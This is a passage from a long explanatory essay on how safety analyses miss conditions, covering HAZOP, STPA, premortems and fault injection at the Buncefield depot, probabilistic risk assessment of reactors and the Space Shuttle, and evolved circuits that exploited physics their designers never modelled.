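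"More" describes what happened shortly before the explosion, when the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. If an alarm sounds when there is room for another 500 cubic metres, the supervisor has 55 minutes to act at the lower rate and 33 at the higher. *Lessons on overfill protection*, a note from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), advises setting alarm levels to allow for the pumping rate and the response time. Whoever sets those levels therefore needs to know the highest rate the pipeline can deliver.

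The "other than" row was also plausible, because there is evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank.

HAZOP's great advantage over FMEA is that it can consider deviations that occur without a broken part. Its weak point is the next step, when the team records what protects the plant against the deviation. A team that writes "independent high-level switch" and moves on has assumed that the switch works, and the guide words don't require anyone to check the switch's lever. The team could also apply the guide words to maintenance work ("no padlock"), but teams that work from pipe drawings have no particular reason to do so.

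The study also takes a lot of time. If six people spend 20 minutes on each of 90 sections of pipe, it takes 180 person-hours. The questions are repetitive, so the ninetieth section probably gets less thought than the first.

### Commands and feedback

Leveson based System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on her view of accidents. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as petrol rising above the tank's safe limit. The analyst then draws who or what controls the process, with an arrow for each command and another for the information that comes back. Next, the analyst checks each command against STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe, shown here for "stop the inflow".

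| How the command is unsafe | Tank 912 |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The tank reaches its limit and petrol keeps coming |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A valve shuts abruptly and the pressure in the pipeline surges |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valves start to close when too little space remains |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The valves reopen before the level has fallen |

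The last step is to work out why each of these might happen, and here the method produces far more than the first two. A supervisor might fail to stop the inflow because the display is wrong or out of sight. The depot had a single screen that showed one tank fully at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. A supervisor might also see the danger and have no way to act. The screen had a red "stop" button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To shut the pipeline in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site, unless the switch shut it automatically. A supervisor might also hesitate, because staff believed that slowing this pipeline could lead to a financial penalty for the company.

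Accounts differ on whether the depot needed a newer version of its gauging system to detect a mismatch between the tank level and the filling data. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions could raise an alarm if the two disagreed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, writes that a similar function was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

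STPA's close fit to Buncefield deserves some suspicion, because the regulators were also looking for management failures and their report is full of the kind of facts an STPA analyst looks for. The method also depends on its diagram, so somebody has to check the arrows against the plant. An analyst who copied the control screen would have drawn an arrow from the stop button to the valves and counted the button as a way to stop the petrol, although it did nothing.

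In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Independent comparisons are less favorable. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, including a train door and an anti-lock brake. These beginners produced more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and reported in 2019 that the two methods gave similar results.

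These studies are small, and the second is a single case. They also count the items analysts listed, and a longer list may only contain more trivial ones. A better test would give analysts a system with a known fault that they had not heard about and record who found it. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has outperformed other methods in such tests, but they teach STPA and so are not ideal judges of it. It seems reasonable to choose STPA where software and people share control, but not to assume that it makes the other methods redundant.

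### The premortem

The premortem, which needs no diagram, is a procedure that the psychologist Gary Klein designed for project teams. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts it with an ordinary review, in which people say what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each until every reason has been read, and the project manager uses the lists to strengthen the plan.

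In a premortem at Buncefield, the announcement would have been "Tank 912 overflowed last night". Several people had relevant answers. One supervisor had already asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Supervisors had brought an alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. The operations manager, who had recently offered his resignation because of the pressure, did not know how often the gauge stuck. A premortem could have brought these facts together within an hour. It could not have revealed the need for the padlock, because a group can only pool what its members know.

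The usual evidence for the technique is a 30% figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who treated an event as certain to have happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. Klein cites the study for his claim that people become 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem*, an overview of the research, that the study measured the number of reasons. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the study does not support the word "correctly".

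Later trials mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one from 2010 in which Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 students a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or cons alone. After proposing solutions, they also regained the most confidence. The ratings did not measure how good the plan was, so it is unclear whether either change was an improvement.

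Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students about a simpler plan, for changing their passwords after a possible security breach. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, but so small a sample could easily miss a real difference. The researchers suggest premortems lead to better ideas, but they had not yet analysed the ideas.

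The most relevant trial is one by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff from 2016, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based. This last result comes close to measuring omissions, although there were only 17 to 25 teams, and brainstorming is a less demanding comparison than a HAZOP would have been.

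The largest set of studies, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), is less encouraging. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted sports results or their own success with health goals and word puzzles. The premortem reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, and it made no difference to whether they did anything to improve their results. These were individuals making personal forecasts, not teams reviewing a plan. Blaming the weather is an excuse for someone trying to get fitter, but the weather may belong on a list of exceptional conditions. The lack of any effect on action is harder to dismiss, and it is similar to the earlier finding that students who described six ways to be late did not change their dates.

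Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed the technique. The contractors were judging their own practice, so their review is better evidence that people find premortems useful than that premortems prevent failures.

A premortem usually takes only an hour or two, but it carries risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the American government, warn that the results may leak and that opponents of a plan may use the exercise to delay or weaken it. They therefore hold premortems quietly in a trusted group and keep no written record. This probably makes people more candid, but it leaves no list of assumptions to check later.

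A premortem takes so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify holding one. Holding one instead of a systematic search would be a mistake, because a premortem does not require participants to examine the parts, flows or commands that none of them is worried about.

### Causing the fault on purpose

All four procedures produce predictions, and some of these are wrong. A supervisor could have tested the prediction "the stop button closes the valves" in a few minutes by pressing the button during a planned pause.

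A test can leave the equipment it checks disabled. Technicians periodically tested the switch on Tank 912 by raising its lever and confirming that the alarm circuit responded. When they released the lever, it could drop into the position that disabled the switch if the padlock was not fitted. The tank could therefore be unprotected after a successful test. Someone should also check the state in which the equipment goes back into service, ideally someone other than the tester.

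Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. It is easiest in software, where a tester can make a disk fail to save a file or make a message disappear, then undo the damage by restarting the program. The best argument for it comes from a 2014 study by Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto. They examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems, including Cassandra and HBase, that spread data or computation over many computers. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the 48, the software had detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly.

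Ariane 5 fits this description, since its inertial units detected the overflow and responded by shutting down. About a third of the catastrophic software failures came from cruder, trivial mistakes in the handling code, such as a handler that only recorded the error, or one that contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic cases. Ordinary tests cover normal operation, so this code may not run until a real error occurs.

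The 92% figure applies only to catastrophic failures, of which the study examined 48, all in one kind of open-source software. The claim that simple tests would have caught them was also made in hindsight. But the researchers then wrote a program that looks for the crudest mistakes and ran it on nine systems without knowing what it would find. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it reported, which answers much of the objection about hindsight, at least for the crudest mistakes.

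A tester can search systematically by taking an existing test, making one operation in it fail, and comparing the result with a normal run. If a program has 1,000 places where an operation can fail and each test takes two minutes, one pass takes about 33 hours. Testing every pair of faults would take almost two years. In 2025, Shangshu Qian and colleagues at Purdue University described CSnake, a tool that avoids testing every pair. It injects one fault at a time and records which other faults each one triggers. If fault A triggers B in one test and B triggers A in another, the tool joins the results into a possible loop, much like the one that brought down the Iberian grid. CSnake reported 15 such bugs in five systems. The developers had confirmed five by the time of publication, so some of the rest may be chains that could never occur in practice.

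Error handling in AI-written code has become a concern as programmers have come to rely on such code. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 sets of proposed changes to open-source programs. It found about 1.7 times as many problems per set in those written with AI, and gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common. The company has a commercial interest in the result, used its own product to find the problems, and could not be certain which changes were written with AI. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that year of the opposite fault, that models seem too worried about exceptions and guard against even the most unlikely ones. Both observations may be right, because code can have many handlers and still handle errors badly. A handler that catches every exception and lets the program continue, for example, hides faults instead of dealing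 with them. Reviewers can therefore learn more about how well code handles errors by making its operations fail than by counting its handlers.

Some faults show up only when a system is under real load. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The risk is acceptable because the worst outcome is an interrupted film. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986, so operators of plants that can kill people need to rehearse on a simulator or with the dangerous material removed. At the Buncefield fuel depot, a supervisor could have frozen the display for one tank during a closely watched delivery to see how long the shift took to notice.

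Fault injection shares a limit with QSIM and fault trees, since testers inject only the faults they have thought of. Its advantage is that they don't have to predict the response. For example, someone who freezes a display to test the alarms may discover that nobody can see the window.

### Signs of a search done for form

An organisation can carry out any of these procedures and learn nothing. The Buncefield depot had a safety report, a loss control manual and independent audits. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the audits checked whether a system existed, but not how good it was or whether anyone used it. A contractor had written the safety report, and the board of the operating company never scrutinised it. Parts of the report were "aspirational", describing the depot as it should have been.

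A reader can often detect an omitted condition without being an engineer. One sign is a list with no reasoning behind it. The depot's list of critical parts was supposed to come from a risk assessment, but whoever compiled it had no real basis for choosing the parts. Another sign is a rule that nobody followed when it applied. The safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody did one when the new switch arrived in 2004. The review would have been a natural time to ask what the padlock was for.

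Analysts can also find omitted conditions by comparing the analysis with what staff already know. The safety report claimed that the depot met industry codes, but employees had seen leaks in the joints of the retaining walls around the tanks. The electronic defect log included none of the gauge's 14 failures. If night-shift staff know of a problem that the analysis omits, the analysts probably did not ask them.

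It also helps to check whether the worst case is broad enough. Before the fire that burned more than 20 tanks at the depot, its assessments had considered a fire in one tank but not in several, although the operator knew that a fire could spread.

Finally, a reader can ask what the search changed. A thorough search usually leads to some change, such as a new flow display, a lower alarm level or a postponed delivery. If every row of the worksheet ends with an existing safeguard and the word "acceptable", the reader should pick one safeguard and ask who last tested it, how they tested it, and what position they left its controls in.

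## Estimating the probability of what the model leaves out

Nobody can be sure that a search for omitted conditions has found everything. The people who decide whether a plant is safe enough still need a figure for the total risk, including the risk from conditions the search missed. In the 1970s, the US government paid for the first serious attempt to calculate such a figure for nuclear reactors.

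### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1975, reactors of the type then used commercially in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without melting any fuel. This record was too short to show how often a core would melt, so a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT tried to calculate the frequency from the failure rates of parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. The study took three years and cost about four million dollars. It was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of its kind. A PRA adds up the probabilities of many separate chains of failures.

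The team combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree for each system gives the probability that it fails, based on data about pumps, valves, operators' mistakes and maintenance errors. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails on 1 in 100 of those occasions, that path leads to a core melt once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up the probabilities of all the paths that ended in a melt and got a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought the true figure could be up to five times higher or lower, a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

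A total of this kind includes only the accident paths that somebody wrote down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that the team had overlooked one that would significantly change the overall risk. It reasoned partly that a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and physicists know what can melt fuel. This narrows the search, but physicists can know that fuel melts when the cooling fails without knowing how many ways the cooling can fail.

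### The Lewis review

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no regulatory report had ever received harsher criticism than the study. The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study's team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which biased the figure upward, and had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which probably biased it downward. But the reviewers were certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

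Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut a reactor down, would all fail together. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three will fail together once in a trillion attempts. If 1 in 100 single failures also makes the other two rods fail, all three will fail together once in a million. The team did not know which model was right, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would be about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and would have preferred the team to give bounds instead of a single number.

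The reviewers also considered completeness, meaning whether a risk analysis includes every important way to fail. They held that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, but an analyst can try to show that the missing accidents would add only a little to the total risk. The group counted an addition as significant if it at least doubled the risk. Nobody had identified an accident that significant in the three years since the study came out. Some members inferred that anything still missing would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

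Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the Lewis report alongside two reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

### Core melts since then

Power reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, about one core melt would be expected. Cores have melted in five large power reactors, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

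| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 | 8% |

The 0.4% figure is misleading because it treats the five meltdowns as independent, even though a single tsunami cut off power to the three Fukushima units. Counting accidents is therefore a fairer test of the estimate. Three accidents where one was expected could be bad luck. Counting reactors gives a better idea of how many ruined cores to plan for.

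The comparison is imperfect even when the counting is right. Rasmussen's team examined two American reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, while Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a quite different design. The count also leaves out several earlier partial melts in experimental and gas-cooled reactors, which would raise the rate. But owners have made many changes since 1979, so an average over the whole period may overstate today's risk. The Commission had warned against applying the 1975 figure to later reactors because it expected them to be safer.

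American reactors are closer to what the team studied, but with one melt in well over 4,000 reactor-years they provide little evidence either way. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three to five. That is a serious error, but it lies within the range the team gave. The claim that the estimate was 12 times too high fits the record less well, since it implies that even the single American melt had only a 2 or 3 percent chance of happening.

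### When the argument itself may be wrong

Few forecasters have 20,000 reactor-years to check their work against. For a danger that has never occurred, the only protection against an omission may be an allowance for the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the risk accordingly:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

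Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument about its probability is sound. An expert who calculates the risk has calculated only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be about a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

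The reader's two numbers now matter more than the expert's. The table shows the total risk for some other choices.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1 in 100 chance of a flaw | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw | 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 910 million |

In the bottom right corner, the reported one in a billion is nearly right. The correction also matters much less when the reported risk is larger. Adding a one-in-a-million term to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 would raise it by only 2%, so the chance of a flaw would have to be far higher to change anyone's mind about a reactor.

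Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it. If an argument concludes that something is almost certain, a flaw in it would lower the estimate. But a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also argue that the formula wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy it.

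### Where the two numbers could come from

Retractions give a rough idea of how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. According to hospital records, staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though the calculation is simple and a patient's life may depend on it. Scientists have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for a simple calculation.

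Longer arguments have more chances to go wrong. One analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. An analyst can also separately estimate how likely it is that the background theory is right, that the model applies it properly and that the arithmetic is correct. For example, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

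The second number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider near Geneva. It depends partly on the kind of flaw, because an arithmetical slip may barely change the answer while a wrong theory may leave no answer. Finding a flaw can even be reassuring, as it was for the collider at Brookhaven. One argument for that collider's safety relied on the fact that the Earth had survived similar natural collisions. In 2005, after the Brookhaven collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would exist to observe it. They corrected for this and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit.

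The number also depends on what other evidence remains when the argument fails. Physicists have given three arguments that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. The first is that the black holes should evaporate. The second is that if they don't evaporate, they should also keep their electric charge, and natural black holes of this kind would already have done visible damage. The third is that even if both of these arguments are wrong, the survival of very dense stars shows that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments by the same people about the same physics may share a mistake, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake would be 100 times larger than the chance of two independent flaws.

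None of this yields a precise figure, and someone who wants a frightening or comforting total can choose numbers that produce it. The formula is more useful for recognising when a reported probability is too small to be informative. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Changing that figure to 10⁻²⁰ would make no practical difference, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is much larger than either probability.

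### A record without failures

A machine that has been running for some time provides a limit of its own, even if the analysis of it is worthless. Suppose it has run *n* times without failing, and each run has the same independent probability *p* of failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be before the record becomes implausible, set this equal to 5%:

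(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3%. If the true probability were higher than that, the machine would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 100 runs without a failure.

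The 200 reactor-years without a melt by 1975 therefore ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 67 per year. Supporting the figure of 1 in 20,000 from the record alone would have required 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, so almost all the confidence in that figure had to come from the fault trees.

The bound holds only if the past runs resemble the next one. Ariane 4's launches, for example, did not resemble Ariane 5's. The rule also assumes that failures are independent and that somebody would have noticed them. It counts a run that nearly ended in disaster as a complete success, which discards some of the most useful evidence in the record.

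### Counting the types seen once

Organisations that record minor incidents can estimate the probability that the next incident will be of a new type. Suppose a plant has logged 200 incidents, and 14 types of incident have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is 14/200, or 7%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

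To check the reasoning by hand, one can remove each of the 200 incidents from the log in turn and see whether the other 199 include one of the same type. If they don't, the removed incident would have surprised anyone who had seen only the others. This happens for 14 incidents, the ones whose type occurred only once. At that rate, if the plant has about 20 incidents a year, it should expect one or two in the coming year of a type not yet in the log.

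This estimate assumes that incidents occur independently and that the mix of types stays the same. A plant that installs new control software is likely to have more surprises than one would estimate from its old log. The estimate also depends on how the safety officer sorts incidents. If the officer files everything under "equipment" or "human error", no type will occur only once and the estimate will be zero. Because the count of 14 is small, the true figure could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower.

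The estimate gives a catch-all branch a size based on evidence, but it doesn't measure how bad the new incident will be, which could be as minor as a new kind of tap leak. It also doesn't measure how often incidents happen, so a plant with a 7% figure and one incident a year may be safer than a plant with a 2% figure and one incident a day.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that people at NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest. He points out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

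NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. But this test favours the engineers, since Feynman was writing after the first loss. Even if we count only the 110 flights after Challenger, one of which ended in disaster, the managers' figure implies only about a 1 in 900 chance of a loss. Two losses are too few to determine the true rate, which could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. The rate also changed as NASA modified the shuttle.

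The shuttle's record before the accident could not have supported the managers' figure. After 24 flights without a loss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 8 on the probability of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on some of those flights. Officials argued that there was a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman objects that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. Erosion on a successful flight was a warning that the seals were not working as designed, as a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam would be.

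The range safety officer had taken the outside view by counting failures in earlier rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100. A shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

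Feynman also tried to estimate how many surprises were still to come in the main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, though some fixes might not have dealt with the real cause. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission needs about 500 seconds, this gives a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems. The guess is crude, but it gives a separate figure for unidentified faults, which the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the engines did not.

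A booster seal destroyed Challenger, and foam from the external tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The main engines caused neither loss. Feynman mentions that nobody had studied the tank or the orbiter as he had studied the engines. Analysts could estimate the level of risk roughly correctly from the history of other rockets without thinking of foam, but that history didn't indicate that anyone should examine the foam.

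### Using an incomplete analysis

Engineers who defend probabilistic risk assessment often agree that its estimates of total risk are unreliable. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT who later served on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued in 2004 that such assessments should inform decisions but never be their only basis. He saw their main value as making people examine thousands of possible accidents and showing which ones contribute most to the risk.

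A ranking can be correct even when the numbers behind it are far off. Suppose an analyst attributes 60 failures in a million hours to a pump, 30 to a valve and 10 to a sensor. If every figure is ten times too low, the pump is still the first thing to fix. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, built a computer program on this idea. It ranks the events in a fault tree by how much they matter to system failure, and it can work with relative failure rates when the absolute rates are unknown. An engineer can use the ranking to decide what to improve or where to put a sensor.

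The best evidence for this defence comes from the study that the critics attacked. Rasmussen's team identified small coolant leaks, disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, and human error as important contributors to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved all three. The study's estimate of the total risk may have been wrong by a factor of five, but anyone who acted on its ranking of the contributors would have worked on the right problems.

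The ranking was partly wrong. The team had concluded that fires and earthquakes contributed negligibly to the risk. The reviewers did not believe this, and an earthquake and its tsunami later caused the Fukushima meltdowns. NASA also came to use a risk assessment of the shuttle to compare upgrades and, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, to support decisions during flights. But that assessment drew on years of flights and two disasters. An early version would have contained only a small part of the risk later discovered, so it could not have ranked the foam as the top risk.

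Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, accept that key decisions about new spacecraft need a risk assessment but question comparing its result directly with a safety threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 500 and the known risks add up to 1 in 510, the system actually meets the threshold only if the analyst has left out almost nothing. Requiring a margin, based on how much early estimates for similar systems understated the risk, would be more sensible.

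Leaving out an interaction can also change the order of the causes already on the list, though leaving out a separate cause does not. For the plant with two pumps, adding a third looks better than moving one to another building only if the analyst ignores shared failures. It is worth repeating the calculation with an allowance for such failures before spending money on the item at the top of the list.

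## Predicting systems that search for their own solutions

A risk assessment treats exceptional conditions as chance events that occur at some rate. This is reasonable for pumps and booster seals. It works less well for a system that generates many options, scores each one and acts on the best, because the system can still pick an option that is rare in the search.

### Rare options and long searches

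Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to choose its timetable. The program tries timetables at random, works out what each would cost and keeps the cheapest. One timetable in 10,000 books the same driver for two rounds at once, which nobody thought to forbid, and it costs less than any other because it saves a wage. If the program tries *n* timetables, the chance that it meets at least one of these is

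1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

| Timetables tried | Chance of choosing an impossible one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

A manager who picked timetables at random would get an impossible one only once in 10,000 picks. The long search almost always ends with an impossible timetable, even though it chooses from the same timetables under the same rules.

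Short trial searches are therefore poor evidence about how a long search will turn out. If the firm tested the program 100 times with 10 timetables each, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no impossible timetables.

The calculation assumes that the program draws timetables independently and that the unforeseen kind scores better than all the rest. Most real searches build on earlier results, so they may reach an unforeseen option much sooner, or never reach it if nothing near it scores well. If the score penalised double booking, a long search would avoid it more reliably than the manager with the hat. Searching harder is dangerous mainly when something the modeller left out scores better than it should.

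### A circuit that used unconnected parts

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a physical electronic circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task, which was to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and zero for the other. A designer would normally use a clock or outside components to time the input. Thompson provided only a 10 by 10 corner of cells on a reconfigurable chip, which a computer can rewire by loading new settings.

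He started with 50 random settings of 1,800 bits each. The computer loaded each setting onto the chip, played the tones and scored the setting by how much the chip's average output differed between tones. It copied the best setting unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 by recombining and slightly altering settings that had scored well. After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials over two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to distinguish the tones perfectly.

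Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. Only about half had any connected path to the output. He held cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each one constant if the circuit still worked. He could not hold the remaining 32 cells constant without harming performance, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of those unconnected cells constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

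Someone who envisioned this circuit's behavior from its wiring diagram, as de Kleer and Brown recommend, would have got it wrong. Such diagrams are normally reliable because designers divide a circuit into parts they can understand and restrict how the parts may interact, so they have mostly prevented the interactions that their model omits. Thompson's search had no such restriction. The chip's makers intended its gates to be either on or off, but the score did not require that, and halfway through the experiment the output consisted of waveforms that he says would look absurd to a digital designer.

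The circuit also came to depend on the conditions of the search. It worked across the temperature range of about 10°C that occurred during the experiment, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the same settings onto another corner of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

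### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Paul Layzell ran a similar search with ten transistors. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal by itself. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* that 10 of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial.

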